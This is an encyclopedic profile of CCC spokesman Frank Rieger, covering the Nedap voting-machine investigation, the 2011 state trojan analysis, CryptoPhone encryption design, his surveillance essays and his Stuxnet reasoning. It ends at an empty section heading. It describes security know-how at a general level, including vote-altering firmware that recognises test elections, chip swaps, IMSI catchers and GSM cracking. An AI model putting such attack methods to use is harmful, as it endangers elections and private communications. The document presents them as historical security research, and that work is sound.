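# Frank Rieger: Chaos Computer Club spokesman, security technologist and author

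## Rieger's career and his work as spokesman of the Chaos Computer Club

Frank Rieger, born in 1971, is a hacker, security technologist and author from East Germany. For decades he was a spokesman for the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German association of hackers that investigates technology and campaigns for privacy and freedom of information, and the largest of its kind in Europe. The post is unpaid, and Rieger held it alongside a career in business.

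Rieger's career began in the 1990s. According to London Speaker Bureau's *Frank Rieger*, a profile from the agency that offers him as a speaker, he has founded several start-ups in data security, navigation services and e-reading. *Frank Rieger*, a biographical note from the Berlin media art festival transmediale, describes him as a co-founder, which is probably more exact. Both describe him as technical director of a company for secure communication, the line of work that produced the CryptoPhone, an encrypted telephone. His writing later reached a wider public. He contributed essays to the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, started the podcast Alternativlos with Felix von Leitner, and published books in 2011, 2013 and 2018 with Constanze Kurz, who was also a spokesperson of the club.

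### The club and the spokesman's office

Wau Holland and others founded the CCC in West Berlin on 12 September 1981. It became famous three years later through Bildschirmtext, an online service that the West German post office ran and advertised heavily. Club members had found a security flaw and told the post office, which kept assuring the public that the system was safe. They then used the flaw to make a Hamburg bank's account pay the club 134,000 marks, and returned the money the next day in front of the press. In much of the club's later work, too, somebody analyses a system, the club publishes the findings, and the operator has to answer in public.

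The club publicises such findings through its magazine, *Datenschleuder* ("data slingshot"), which has appeared at irregular intervals since 1984, and at the Chaos Communication Congress, held every year in late December. The 32nd congress, in 2015, drew 12,000 people, and the club's *CCC lädt alle Model Citizens zum 40C3* (2026) invites people to the 40th, from 27 to 30 December 2026. In December 2024, speakers at the 38th congress demonstrated security holes in Germany's new electronic patient record. Within weeks, on 14 January 2025, the club issued a statement calling on those responsible to finally close the holes and be open about how the system works.

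The Chaos Computer Club attacks ministries and companies, so it cannot easily depend on them for money. Its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 01.01.2025* (2026), reports income of about 522,000 euros for 2025, of which some 469,000 came from membership fees. That December the club had 8,553 members and 39 recognised local groups, most of them in Germany and a few in Austria and Switzerland. It pays each group 750 euros a quarter.

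An elected board runs the association. The spokespersons explain it to outsiders, and much of that is press work. For example, in *Hackers deplore data security*, a Deutsche Welle interview during the 2015 congress, Martin (2015) asked Rieger what the motto "Gated Communities" had to do with the internet. Rieger applied the term for fenced-off housing estates to online services that providers wall off from the rest of the network.

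Rieger's work for the club is also political. The club's entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), lists Rieger, Andreas Lehner and Linus Neumann as the three people who represented its interests to parliament and government in April 2024. The club declared no paid lobbying staff and no more than 10,000 euros in lobbying spending for the previous year.

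Rieger's start date as spokesman is harder to establish than his end date. The agency profile gives the years 1990 to 2025. He would have been 18 or 19 at the start, which is plausible because Andy Müller-Maguhn, born in the same year, also became a spokesman in 1990, but the agency profile is the only source for the start date. The later years are better documented. The Chaos Computer Club's *Speaker*, a page from its 2020 conference, calls him the club's spokesperson, and the register lists him among its representatives in 2024.

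By May 2026 Rieger was no longer in the register. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists Lehner and Neumann again, now with Matthias Marx and Elina Eickstädt. His absence fits the agency's date well, but it does not prove that he gave up the office in 2025, because the register lists lobbyists rather than spokespersons. Neither the agency nor the club has given a reason for his leaving.

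### The Nedap voting computers

The best documented case from his time as spokesman concerns voting computers. In the German federal election of 2005, roughly two million people in five states voted on computers from the Dutch manufacturer Nedap. The machines were used in 39 voting districts, according to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2009). Towns had bought them expecting faster results and lower costs, and hoping for fewer accidentally spoiled ballots and an easier search for polling station volunteers.

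*Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) later decided the matter, describes how the machines worked. A voter pressed keys beneath a printed sheet that imitated the ballot paper and checked the choice on a small display. The computer stored each vote on a removable memory module, then added up the votes at the end of the day and printed the totals, leaving no paper ballots to recount. The software was stored on two memory chips under a screwed-down cover with two seals from the manufacturer. Germany's national metrology institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, had tested the design, but the interior ministry refused to show the public the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets.

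The CCC and a Dutch foundation whose name means "We do not trust voting computers" carried out their own investigation of the ES3B, a Dutch model of NEDAP voting computer. Rieger, Constanze Kurz and the Dutch hacker Rop Gonggrijp wrote up the results in *Beschreibung und Auswertung der Untersuchungen an NEDAP-Wahlcomputern* (2007), and considered them fully transferable to the types approved in Germany.

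They began by copying the program out of the chips. Processor instructions are close to unreadable for people, so they used a commercial analysis tool, IDA Pro, to rebuild a readable version of the source code step by step. This took little effort. The program was very simple, in essence an electronic tally sheet with a mark for every key press, and was built with methods from the early 1990s. They concluded that the code contained hardly anything worth protecting as a business secret, and that keeping it secret only hindered independent checks, because a fraudster could extract it exactly as they had.

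The investigators then made the voting machine play chess. Jan Groenendaal, who produced its software, had written that he would like to see proof of the claim that it could, since it was built only for elections. The investigators adapted a freely available chess program, leaving out its endgame library for lack of memory, and laid a magnetic chessboard over the voting keys. A player moved by pressing a piece down on its square, and the computer's replies appeared on the display. The chess program was good publicity, and it also tested their work, because a completely new program that used all the system's functions could run only if they had understood the system. It also showed that the machine could run a program that counted votes fraudulently.

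They wrote that program as well. The manipulated version kept most of the original software and added jumps to new code at a few critical points. In the simplest form, someone entered the name of a favoured party in advance. When a voter chose another party, the display confirmed that choice, but the machine stored a vote for the favoured party. A more elaborate form kept the real votes in internal memory until the polls closed, then wrote a result with percentages set before the election.

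The manufacturer had proposed trial elections on a random sample of machines as a safeguard. The investigators therefore designed their program to recognise a trial. If many votes arrived within a short time, or if somebody switched the machine on, off and on again, the program treated this as a test and returned the correct result. This seems to be the strongest finding in the report, because the same method defeats any test that the program can distinguish from a real election.

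Installing the program in a machine required replacing its two chips. Kurz and colleagues bought the tools for less than 500 euros and new chips for about 10 euros a pair. After brief training, a person with little technical knowledge could swap the chips in under five minutes, and a practised person needed about one. Nedap had meanwhile introduced chips that nobody could overwrite. Kurz and colleagues replied that no sensible attacker would overwrite the originals, because plugging in a prepared pair was quicker.

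An attacker would need access to the machines, so the Chaos Computer Club sent observers to a 2008 vote in Hesse to test the obvious objection that officials kept them under supervision. The club reported that one community had kept all nine of its voting computers in private homes overnight, which the authority there called established practice. In two polling stations, observers sat alone with the machines for a long time before the officials arrived. Dirk Engling, not Rieger, spoke for the club here.

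Rieger was an investigator and author, and his work went beyond the one report. In *NEDAP-Wahlcomputer*, published in the journal *Informatik Spektrum*, Kurz and Rieger (2007) described the manipulation of hardware and software for a professional readership. In November 2007, Rieger, Kurz and Gonggrijp gave written evidence to a committee of the Hamburg parliament, which was considering a digital pen for marking ballots. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zur Anhörung Digitaler Wahlstift im Verfassungsausschuß der Hamburger Bürgerschaft*, Gonggrijp, Kurz and Rieger (2007) warned that their assessment had to remain incomplete because the city wanted a decision in a great hurry and they had received neither the evaluation reports for the essential certifications nor the technical documentation.

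The lawsuit against the Nedap machines was brought not by the club but by the political scientist Joachim Wiesner and his son Ulrich, a physicist, according to EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany*, an article from a European network of digital rights groups. They had objected to the 2005 election result, and the Bundestag, the German parliament, rejected the objection in December 2006. Knapp (2009), in *Alles Bingo oder was?*, a talk at a club conference in Cologne, dates their complaint to the Constitutional Court to 12 February 2007, more than three months before the CCC's report came out. Their main argument was that the public could not watch the machines count the votes, whereas anyone can watch the count at the polling station in an ordinary German election. This argument did not depend on showing that the machines could be hacked. They accepted that a machine might make up for the lack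 of a public count, for instance by printing a paper record that the voter could inspect.

The evidence the judges gathered connects the report to the ruling. Knapp recounts that the court requested statements from the CCC, the metrology institute and the interior ministry, and that the judges asked the officials and experts very critical questions at the hearing.

On 3 March 2009 the court held that the use of the Nedap machines in 2005 had violated the constitution. All essential steps of an election must be open to public examination, and when voting machines are used, citizens must be able to check those steps reliably and without special knowledge. The federal ordinance on voting machines did not ensure this, so it was unconstitutional to that extent. The court rejected the rest of the complaints. Although the club had demonstrated that fraud was possible, the 2005 results stood because,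 as EDRi reported, there was no evidence of actual errors.

The Chaos Computer Club (2009) greeted the court's decision as one against voting computers as such and announced that the Nedap machines would be "consigned to the scrap heap of history". The club was right about the Nedap machines. According to *Voting machines*, a page from the Bundeswahlleiterin, the federal official in charge of elections, the 2005 Bundestag election was the last in which authorities could use voting machines. But the club read the decision too broadly, because the court set a condition that a future machine could in principle meet.

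The condition has little to do with chips and seals, since even a perfectly secure machine would fail it if only engineers could tell that it was secure. It is therefore hard to say how much the technical report contributed. The judges could have reached the same principle without it, but after the report it must have been far harder to maintain that an expert test behind closed doors could adequately replace public scrutiny.

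### The state trojan

On 8 October 2011 the club published an analysis of a state trojan (*Staatstrojaner*), the German name for software that authorities secretly install on a suspect's device to monitor it. The police wanted such programs because internet telephone services usually encrypt a call before it leaves the computer, so a tap on the line yields only encrypted data and investigators have to listen on the device itself. The Constitutional Court had allowed this only for telephone calls and had demanded technical and legal safeguards to enforce the limit.

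The program the club analyzed could also capture images of the screen, control the computer remotely, and download and run further software, so its abilities had no fixed limit. The club argued that these functions directly contradicted the court's ruling, even if no officer ever used them, because the court had required a technical barrier and the program had none.

The program was also poorly made. Commands to it were not encrypted, and it did not check who had sent them, so a stranger could exploit a computer that the police had infected. It encrypted the recordings it sent back, but so badly that the encryption was useless. It also routed all the data through a server in the United States, outside German jurisdiction.

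The Federal Ministry of the Interior replied that the Federal Criminal Police Office had not used this software, but its statement did not rule out use by one of Germany's state police forces. Other clues pointed to DigiTask, a German company. A confidential memo that WikiLeaks had published in 2008 described a DigiTask product with matching behaviour, and the company later admitted selling surveillance software to governments.

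The club published this analysis under its own name while Rieger was one of its spokespersons. The following year, the CCC received the Werner Holtfort Prize for its commitment to civil and human rights, and Kurz and Rieger were also named as recipients.

### The NSA inquiry and the digital charter

In 2014 a Bundestag committee of inquiry heard Rieger as a technical expert. The Bundestag had set up the committee after Edward Snowden, a former contractor of the US National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed how extensively the agency and its partners were monitoring communications. The London Speaker Bureau and re:publica's *#rp19 speaker Frank Rieger* (2019), a notice from a Berlin conference on digital society, both mention the appearance. Experts explain the technology to members of parliament, who use this knowledge to question officials and judge their answers. The committee wanted Rieger's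 knowledge of networks and encryption, which he also worked with in his day job.

Rieger was also one of the initiators of the Charter of Digital Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which is a proposal from a group of private citizens, not EU law. The charter suggests what the rules should be, whereas the club usually tests whether systems comply with existing ones.

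## The CryptoPhone and Rieger's work on secure communication

Rieger's day job was at the Berlin company GSMK (Gesellschaft für Sichere Mobile Kommunikation, or "company for secure mobile communication"). Its best-known product is the CryptoPhone, a telephone that encrypts calls itself instead of relying on the network.

### The weak points of an ordinary call

An ordinary mobile phone encrypts a call only as far as the base station, the antenna that connects it to the network. From there the call crosses the operator's network unencrypted, sometimes over microwave links between masts, according to GSMK's *General Questions*. A corrupt phone company employee can listen in, and so can an outsider with a small rooftop antenna near a microwave link. Newitz's October 2004 newspaper column *Wiretap This!* describes Rieger sketching the weak points on a whiteboard. Large companies often have a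 base station on their own roof, so a spy who taps it picks up some of the mobile calls made in and around the building.

The radio link between phone and base station is vulnerable too. An IMSI catcher is a small fake base station that nearby phones connect to instead of the real one. It can weaken or switch off the encryption, and it passes the call on to the real network so the callers notice nothing. This is a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone sits between two parties and poses to each as the other.

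An eavesdropper can also record the radio signal and break the cipher of GSM, the second-generation mobile standard. The equipment was extremely expensive in 2003. *Eavesdropping on GSM Calls*, by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, describes how two researchers later did this at a Chaos Communication Congress with a laptop, free software and four phones that cost less than 15 dollars each. Network operators had dismissed a demonstration the year before, arguing that an attacker would struggle to find a particular phone and pick out its signal.

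Newer networks have better ciphers, as GSMK acknowledges. But the encryption still ends at the base station, so the operator can still listen to calls. End-to-end encryption removes that weakness because only the two phones can decrypt the call.

### How the company arose

The idea for the CryptoPhone came from the Netherlands. Rop Gonggrijp, who later investigated the Nedap machines with Rieger, began work on it in 2001 with Barry Wels, a Dutch hacker known for picking locks. In *The CryptoPhone*, a talk at an American hacker conference, Gonggrijp (2004) gave a political reason for the project. He argued that even small countries could now afford to store every phone call forever and that the laws against it would not last, so the only answer was strong encryption on a massive scale.

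GSMK dates its founding to 2003. *Rop Gonggrijp*, a 2005 biographical note from the Chaos Computer Club, calls Gonggrijp the founder of "NAH6/GSMK Cryptophone". NAH6 was his Amsterdam firm, but the Berlin company seems to have had other owners. When Schneier (2007) asked readers about the phone in the blog post *GSMK CryptoPhone G10i*, one replied that the company register listed Andy Müller-Maguhn, Björn Rupp and Rieger. Rieger joined the discussion and did not correct this. He was chief technology officer when Newitz met him in 2004, and *The CryptoPhone Project* (Rieger and Wels, 2006), a conference talk, gave him the same title. Rupp was chief executive in 2015, while Müller-Maguhn's daily role in the business is less well documented.

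The first model went on sale in November 2003, and Rieger gave a talk called *Behind the CryptoPhone* at the club's congress the following month. *Cryptophone locks out snoopers*, a launch report reposted by Grigg (2003), gives a price of 1,799 euros per handset. The hardware was an ordinary HTC smartphone with a heavily modified Microsoft operating system. GSMK sold the phone only directly to customers, to prevent tampering in transit.

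Both callers needed a CryptoPhone, or at least a PC with a modem and GSMK's free Windows program. In *Mobile phone call encryption*, a talk at the 2006 congress, Wouters and Honeywell called this requirement the product's disadvantage and proposed a workaround using other phones.

### An encrypted call, step by step

The phone first converts speech into data with a codec, a program that compresses sound. In the original version, the codec reduced the signal to 4.8 kilobits per second, which fit within the 9.6 kilobits per second of a GSM data call. GSMK uses only codecs with a constant data rate, because an eavesdropper could learn something from a rate that varied with the speech, even without decrypting the call.

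To encrypt this data, the phones need a secret key. They establish one at the start of the call, over a line that others can hear, using Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Both phones use a large prime number p and a base g, neither of which is secret. The first phone picks a random secret number a and sends g^a mod p, the remainder after dividing g^a by p. The second picks b and sends g^b mod p. Each phone then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret number, mod p, which gives both phones g^(ab) mod p.

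With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, the phones send 8 and 19, and both get 2. An eavesdropper who sees 8 and 19 has to work back to 6 or 15. This is easy with numbers this small, but infeasible with the 4,096-bit numbers in a CryptoPhone, which have more than 1,200 digits. The secret numbers must also be unpredictable, so GSMK gathers randomness from noise in the microphone signal and irregularities in the phone's clock, among other sources.

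The phones convert the shared result into 256-bit keys for two ciphers, AES and Twofish. Each cipher produces a stream of random-looking bits, and the phone combines both streams with the speech data bit by bit. The receiving phone generates the same streams and removes them. If someone finds a weakness in one cipher, the other still protects the call. Both phones erase the keys when the call ends, so someone who later seizes a phone cannot use it to decrypt a recording of the call.

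GSMK's *Cryptophone G10i+*, a product page from 2009, advertised an effective key length of 256 bits. This overstated the phone's security, because GSMK's *CryptoPhone Security Kernel FIPS 140-2 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2009), written for a US government certification, rated the key exchange at only 149 bits, and an attacker would target the weaker part. The difference hardly matters in practice, since nobody can try 2^149 keys. A bigger problem is that the certified mode excludes the double encryption GSMK advertises as a unique feature. The US standard does not approve Twofish, and the software runs in its approved mode only when Twofish is off.

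Diffie-Hellman alone does not stop a man in the middle, who can exchange keys separately with each caller, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passes. This attack leaves the two phones with different keys. To detect it, each phone displays a six-letter code derived from the result of the exchange. Each speaker reads three of the letters aloud, and the other compares them with the display.

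Two unrelated codes of n symbols from an alphabet of A symbols match by chance with probability 1/A^n. For a six-letter code, assuming it can use all 26 letters, this is 1/26^6, or about 1 in 309 million. If only one speaker checks, only three letters count and the chance rises to 1/26^3, or 1 in 17,576, which still makes an eavesdropper unlikely to go unnoticed.

These odds hold only if the attacker gets a single try. Otherwise a man in the middle could test secret numbers until the two codes matched, and a fast computer can get through a few hundred million attempts quickly. GSMK's design therefore makes each phone commit to its value early in the exchange by sending a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of it. If a phone later switches to a different value, the other phone will notice.

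One of Schneier's readers objected that the callers would need a second secure line to compare codes. Another answered that recognizing each other's voices is enough. An attacker would have to imitate both speakers convincingly and insert the false letters at exactly the right moment. Relying on voices was safer in 2007 than it is today, when software can copy a voice, and it never helped two people who had not spoken before.

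### What published source code can prove

Strong ciphers are of little use if the program leaks the key. A manufacturer may make a mistake or build in a backdoor, and the buyer of a sealed device can't detect either. In December 2003, a few weeks after the launch, *CryptoPhone source and CryptoPhone for Windows released* (Wels, 2003) announced that anyone could download the full source code.

This set GSMK apart from its competitors. In *Eavesdropping-proof phone hits market* (2003), a news agency's launch report, the company stressed that it had no ties to national security organisations, unlike rivals such as the Swiss firm Crypto AG. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and the West German foreign intelligence service had secretly bought Crypto AG decades earlier and rigged its machines.

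Published code lets outsiders check that a program uses its ciphers correctly and has no backdoor. Even a published description helps. Paul Crowley, another commenter on Schneier's blog, noticed from GSMK's description of its encryption that it lacked a message authentication code, a checksum that reveals whether someone has altered the data in transit.

But buyers also need to know that the phone runs the published code. GSMK allows reviewers to compile the code and compare the result with the phone's software, but they must then delete what they compiled and may not share or reuse the code. Howe (2003), replying to the announcement in *CryptoPhone source and CryptoPhone for Windows released*, questioned a licence that allowed copies only for a person's own review. GSMK says it does not want competitors to build products from its work. Access also seems to have narrowed. The code was still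 online in 2009, but GSMK now says inspections usually happen late in a purchase and are mostly done by the customer's own specialists, though it also offers reviews to academics.

The operating system was a bigger gap. Several of Schneier's readers pointed out that the phone ran on Windows Mobile, which Microsoft had not fully opened to inspection. Rieger replied that GSMK had removed the riskiest parts and had, for example, disabled picture messages, which let an attacker send 100 kilobytes of data through badly written software on the phone. He agreed that an open system would in theory be more trustworthy, but he knew of no phone with one that GSMK could sell. His answer was sensible for 2007, but it left a risk because spyware on the handset can get around the encryption, as the state trojan did on computers.

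The baseband processor, the separate chip that handles the radio connection, poses the same danger. An attacker who takes it over through a fake base station may be able to capture speech directly from the microphone. GSMK's current mobile phones have a "baseband firewall" that is supposed to detect and block such attacks. The company says no other mobile phone in the world can do this, but offers no independent test as evidence.

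Encrypting a call does not hide who called whom. Early CryptoPhones placed a data call through the phone network, so the operator still knew both numbers. Newer ones connect over the internet through GSMK's servers, and the company says it camouflages the traffic so that an observer cannot tell who is speaking with whom. The servers presumably still have to identify both phones to connect them. Organisations that do not want to trust GSMK with that information can run their own servers.

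Ordinary phones still have privacy problems of this kind. According to ntv's *Sicherheitslücke bei Handy-Anrufen aufgedeckt* (2026), journalists from the Bavarian public broadcaster made 70 test calls and found a possibly serious security gap that could expose users' data to third parties.

### Customers and objections

When the CryptoPhone came out, Dutch security specialists warned that it could hinder the police, who were tapping 12,000 numbers a year. Simon Davies, director of the campaign group Privacy International, welcomed it because he considered the level of surveillance "breathtaking". Both had a point, since encryption that stops a corrupt phone company employee from listening in also stops police who have a warrant.

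Governments were also customers. Rieger told Newitz that NATO representatives had taken CryptoPhones into peace negotiations and that police forces used them in undercover operations. One of Schneier's readers argued that a company in this position could not be trusted, because it would go bankrupt if it refused a government that demanded a backdoor. Rieger answered that GSMK had declined several substantial government contracts for this reason. He added that if one government got a backdoor, another would soon demand access to it. His second argument is stronger, because outsiders cannot check the refused contracts.

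The CryptoPhone's price is harder to defend. A pair cost more than 4,000 euros in 2004, although GSMK supplied several phones at a reduced rate to human rights organisations in heavily monitored countries. Gonggrijp had called for encryption on a massive scale, which was not possible with an expensive phone that worked only with other CryptoPhones. Free messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp later made encryption available on that scale.

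### Later products and the company today

GSMK had added landline and satellite versions by 2006. It also developed encrypted desk phones with the manufacturer Snom (VARinsights, 2015) and, with Deutsche Telekom, an app that encrypts calls on ordinary smartphones. In October 2015, Deutsche Telekom offered a single licence for the app at 19.95 euros a month (*opening up encrypted calls to small businesses*, 2015). Germany's Federal Office for Information Security approved the app for calls classified "for official use only". According to Deutsche Telekom, this was the first time the office had allowed government agencies to make confidential calls on an iPhone.

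Rieger's company GSMK was Deutsche Telekom's partner for the app, but Telekom's *Vita*, a short profile of him, names neither GSMK nor the start-ups he co-founded. GSMK is the only one of his companies with a well-documented history.

GSMK was still in business in 2026. Its current product page, *High-Assurance, End-to-End Secure Communications Solutions*, lists the same two ciphers and 4,096-bit key exchange that Rieger described in 2007. According to the page, the company has customers in more than 50 countries. GSMK now also sells systems that help mobile operators, regulators and security authorities defend whole networks against illegal interception and tracking. The Science Museum and the Victoria and Albert Museum in London both have CryptoPhones in their permanent collections.

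Rieger probably kept his job in the industry after leaving the club's office, because the agency profile that records his departure still lists him as a technical director.

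## Essays, talks and the Alternativlos podcast

In December 2005, two years after the first CryptoPhone went on sale, Rieger published "We lost the war. Welcome to the world of tomorrow", an essay arguing that hackers had lost the fight against mass surveillance. It appeared in English in issue 89 of the Chaos Computer Club's *die datenschleuder*, whose cover carried the German word for "declaration of surrender". He and Rop Gonggrijp gave a talk with the same title at the club's congress that month.

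### The official's forecast

Rieger dates the defeat to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Until the day before, he writes, there was a reasonable chance of taming surveillance technology. Campaigners had defeated the Clipper chip, a US government plan for an encryption chip that the authorities could unlock, and the old restrictions on cryptography were gone.

He also thinks democracy is already over. He argues that senior civil servants, who stay while ministers come and go, make the real decisions, and that elections mainly absorb the energy of people who might otherwise threaten the status quo. He gives no example, and the later court victory of two private citizens over the Nedap machines counts against this view.

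Rieger then asks the reader to take the view of a 60-year-old official who has access to the key data and prepares policy for the coming decades. This official expects five kinds of trouble, beginning with unemployment. Robots take over much of the remaining manual work and companies move office work to India and China, leaving a third to a half of working-age people without a real paid job. At some point a repressive police force costs the state less than benefits do. Climate change makes whole regions uninhabitable, and disaster relief uses up public money. Africa and Latin America suffer first, so far more people try to reach the West than its governments want to admit, and Europe responds with fortified borders, identity checks and biometrics.

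The official also expects oil to become so expensive that countries have to rebuild their energy supply. How painful this is depends on how early they start. The last danger is that genetic engineering and nanotechnology could let skilled individuals cause a catastrophe. Governments will therefore want to keep such knowledge inside trusted companies and agencies, and to watch anyone else who has it.

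The official concludes from all this that the state must invest massively in internal security. Each crisis makes it easier to offer the public a choice between dangerous freedom and safety under state protection. The outcome is a police state with democratic approval, which keeps its surveillance discreet so that ordinary citizens feel protected. Terrorism is only the current justification, and others will follow.

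Rieger next argued that surveillance could lead to selective enforcement. Cameras, phone location data, shopping records and records of who calls whom already existed in 2005, and he expected software to combine these sources. Intelligence agencies can stay silent about most of what they learn, but police generally have to act on any offence they discover. Nobody can live in a complex society without breaking a rule now and then, so a complete record would contain offences by almost everyone. The police could not pursue them all and would have to choose, and a government could use that choice against its opponents while staying within the law. In *We Lost The War*, his congress talk with Gonggrijp, Rieger added that an algorithm might make that choice.

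This is the best argument in the essay because it doesn't depend on a secret plan, only on the data existing and honest police officers enforcing ordinary laws.

Other passages do assume a plan, and it is not always clear whether Rieger is speaking for himself or as the official. He drops the official's point of view only after the passage on selective enforcement. Before that, he calls anti-terrorism measures a conscious, long-planned preparation for the coming crises and blames senseless intelligence operations for feeding the threat. These are evidently his own accusations, since no official would put it that way, and he offers no evidence for the planning.

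The official made the five forecasts, but Rieger largely shared them. In the talk he said there was already not enough work for everybody, and he spoke of a future in which two thirds of the population would have no meaningful work, well above the essay's figure. He disagreed with the official about how to respond, since he thought the future did not have to be so dark.

### What Rieger asked of hackers

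Rieger expected it to take a couple of decades for society to move back towards freedom. He did not favour retreating to the countryside, which he thought might suit people who enjoy getting up at five to milk cows. He thought campaigning in parliament and the courts could win some battles and slow the loss of freedom, but he put more faith in building things because he expected new technology and public panic to undo many of the victories.

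Anonymity mattered more to Rieger than encryption. Even if nobody can decrypt a message, a record of who contacts whom is enough to pick out the people worth watching. His own company's early CryptoPhones did not hide this record. He wanted anonymity tools in general use, because every additional user makes the others harder to identify. He also wanted networks with no central point that a government could shut down.

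Rieger also asked hackers to use their day jobs to help. Someone who builds a web shop or a database often has some freedom in the design, and he wanted them to use it to collect as little data as possible. He reminded them that they would not keep the job forever and that their successors would probably care less about privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has made data minimisation a legal duty since 2018.

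His advice on security flaws is more doubtful. He wanted researchers to tell the manufacturer about a new flaw only after publishing enough for people to detect attacks that used it. Otherwise, he argued, the manufacturer would pass the flaw to its country's intelligence agencies, which could exploit it for months until a fix came out. He called such agreements between manufacturers and agencies well known but cited no source. He also did not discuss how early publication can help criminals find the flaw.

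The most unusual proposal concerns hackers who had taken jobs building surveillance systems. Rieger would have liked the industry to die from lack of talent, but he did not expect it to. He suggested offering them "private moral absolution in exchange for knowledge", which he compared to the medieval sale of indulgences. They would reveal what the systems could do, what the agencies were planning and which scandals were still hidden. Other hackers would protect them by building anonymous channels for submitting documents and removing traces that could identify the source. These hackers would also need ways to spot the disinformation that agencies were bound to feed into the channels.

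As the comparison with indulgences suggests, somebody could accept the offer and keep building the system with a clear conscience. But shunning such people would have yielded no information, and Rieger thought hackers knew very little about what the agencies could do.

### The objections and the review of 2015

Gonggrijp and Rieger had not meant to recommend surrender, although press reports described hackers raising the white flag. At the start of the talk, Gonggrijp warned that the two of them might convince the audience of doom and then fail to explain what to do about it. He also said that events in the Netherlands had depressed him for two years. In the programme entry, *We lost the war*, he and Rieger argued that hackers had to choose their battles because fighting on every front would demotivate the activists they depended on.

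At the 32nd congress, in December 2015, the two men returned to the subject and answered their critics. Rieger said that an unpromising reality was no reason to be depressed. To complaints that the 2005 talk had used the word "they" too loosely for the enemy, he replied that the world was too complex for large conspiracies, but that freedom still had powerful opponents. This was a retreat from the essay's references to "conspiracies" and long-term planning. Later in the talk he said that if a politician suddenly changed course on a matter important to the intelligence agencies, one could be "pretty certain" that the agencies had compromising information about him. That does not follow, since politicians also change their minds for other reasons, such as a shift in public opinion.

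Another objection was that nobody can lose a war for civil liberties, because the struggle never ends. Gonggrijp accepted this but argued that some things are much easier to prevent than to undo. His main example was general surveillance, which creates power structures that are very hard to remove.

Gonggrijp also argued that surveillance had grown because it had become cheaper, not because danger had increased. Terrorists had killed more people in Europe in the 1960s and 1970s than in later decades, he said, yet nobody had talked of discarding basic civil rights. His point about cost is plausible, but he overstated the contrast with earlier decades. In 1977, West Germany passed a law that allowed the authorities to cut off imprisoned terrorism suspects from all outside contact, including with their lawyers.

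Rieger judged that their forecasts had been mostly right. The one error he admitted concerned oil, which was cheap in 2015 when he had expected it to cost a fortune. He was too generous about some of the others:

- He counted the financial crisis of 2008 as a success, but the essay contains no forecast of a banking collapse.
- He called the forecasts on climate and refugees largely vindicated. His evidence included a storm in Iceland and mild German winters, which are weather rather than climate, and he said that the refugees from climate change were still "around the corner".
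- He was on firmer ground with surveillance. Telephone and internet companies had to retain customers' data in some countries, and Snowden had revealed spying on a scale that many people would have dismissed as paranoia in 2005.

Snowden also supplied the kind of inside knowledge the essay had called for, and Rieger counted this as a success. But the effect disappointed him, and he now called it naive to have believed that people would change the system if they only knew the facts. He compared transparency to brushing one's teeth, because a society has to keep doing it even though it cures nothing by itself. He wanted individuals to have as much privacy as possible and powerful institutions to be as transparent as possible, and he saw the hackers' task as preserving society's ability to change.

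Both speakers discussed machines in 2015, although neither mentioned artificial intelligence by name. Rieger expected that cheap cameras able to recognise faces and read moods would be everywhere, and that household objects such as refrigerators would report on their owners. He thought that automation, together with the arrival of refugees, would probably strengthen the political right. Gonggrijp described the American drone campaign as the beginning of a permanent, undeclared war fought by robots.

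*We Lost*, a short text Magnus Eriksson and Evan Roth wrote about ten years after the first talk, is more critical of the talk's remaining hope than of its pessimism. The speakers had imagined that by 2015 people might have had enough and would prosecute the "criminals of the security industry". Eriksson and Roth found this promise the most depressing part because it had not come true. They recommended ending failed projects deliberately, while the people involved still cared about them. In 2015 Rieger and Gonggrijp in effect postponed the reckoning again, urging hackers to collect evidence against the fossil fuel industry for trials that might take place before their children grew old.

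### Stuxnet in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung

Rieger reached a different readership through the Feuilleton, the culture and debate section of the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ). Frank Schirrmacher, one of the newspaper's publishers, ran the section until his death in 2014 and made digital technology one of its main subjects.

On 22 September 2010 the FAZ printed a long article by Rieger about Stuxnet, a computer worm found in industrial control systems in Iran. Foreign Policy Blogs' *Was Stuxnet Aimed Specifically at Natanz?* (2010) summarises his reasoning, which starts with the price of the worm's components. Stuxnet exploited four previously unknown software flaws, which typically sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars each on the black market, for example to gangs that want to extract money from banks. Whoever made Stuxnet used them for sabotage instead. The worm also carried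 two stolen digital signatures, which made computers accept it as genuine software. Rieger concluded that one or more national intelligence agencies had built it.

Rieger inferred from the worm's behaviour that its target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm entered a computer from a USB stick and searched the connected machines for WinCC, a Siemens program for controlling industrial plants. Once it had infected a network, it appeared able to synchronise sabotage across many control systems while the control room displays showed nothing wrong. An enrichment plant fits this description well because it runs many identical centrifuges. According to Eurasia Review's *German Cyber-Security Expert*, other specialists had suspected the reactor at Bushehr.

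Later evidence supports Rieger on both points. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reported that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain. In 2012 the New York Times reported that Stuxnet was an American government project with Israeli participation. A German commentary, translated by Watching America as *Welcome to the Era of Cyberwarfare*, treated the report as confirmation of a well-informed rumour. Langner Group's analysis of the code, *Das erste Experiment in cyberphysischer Waffentechnologie* (2013), identified two separate attack routines, the more complex of which was meant to damage the centrifuge rotors through excess pressure.

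Rieger's dates were less accurate. He believed that the designers set the worm to stop in January 2009, and that it survived only on computers with the wrong date. This seemed to match a drop in output at Natanz that international inspectors reported in February 2009, and a report of an accident there that WikiLeaks published by July. But the centrifuges that Albright and colleagues counted were replaced about a year after the worm had supposedly stopped.

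### Drones and digital weapons

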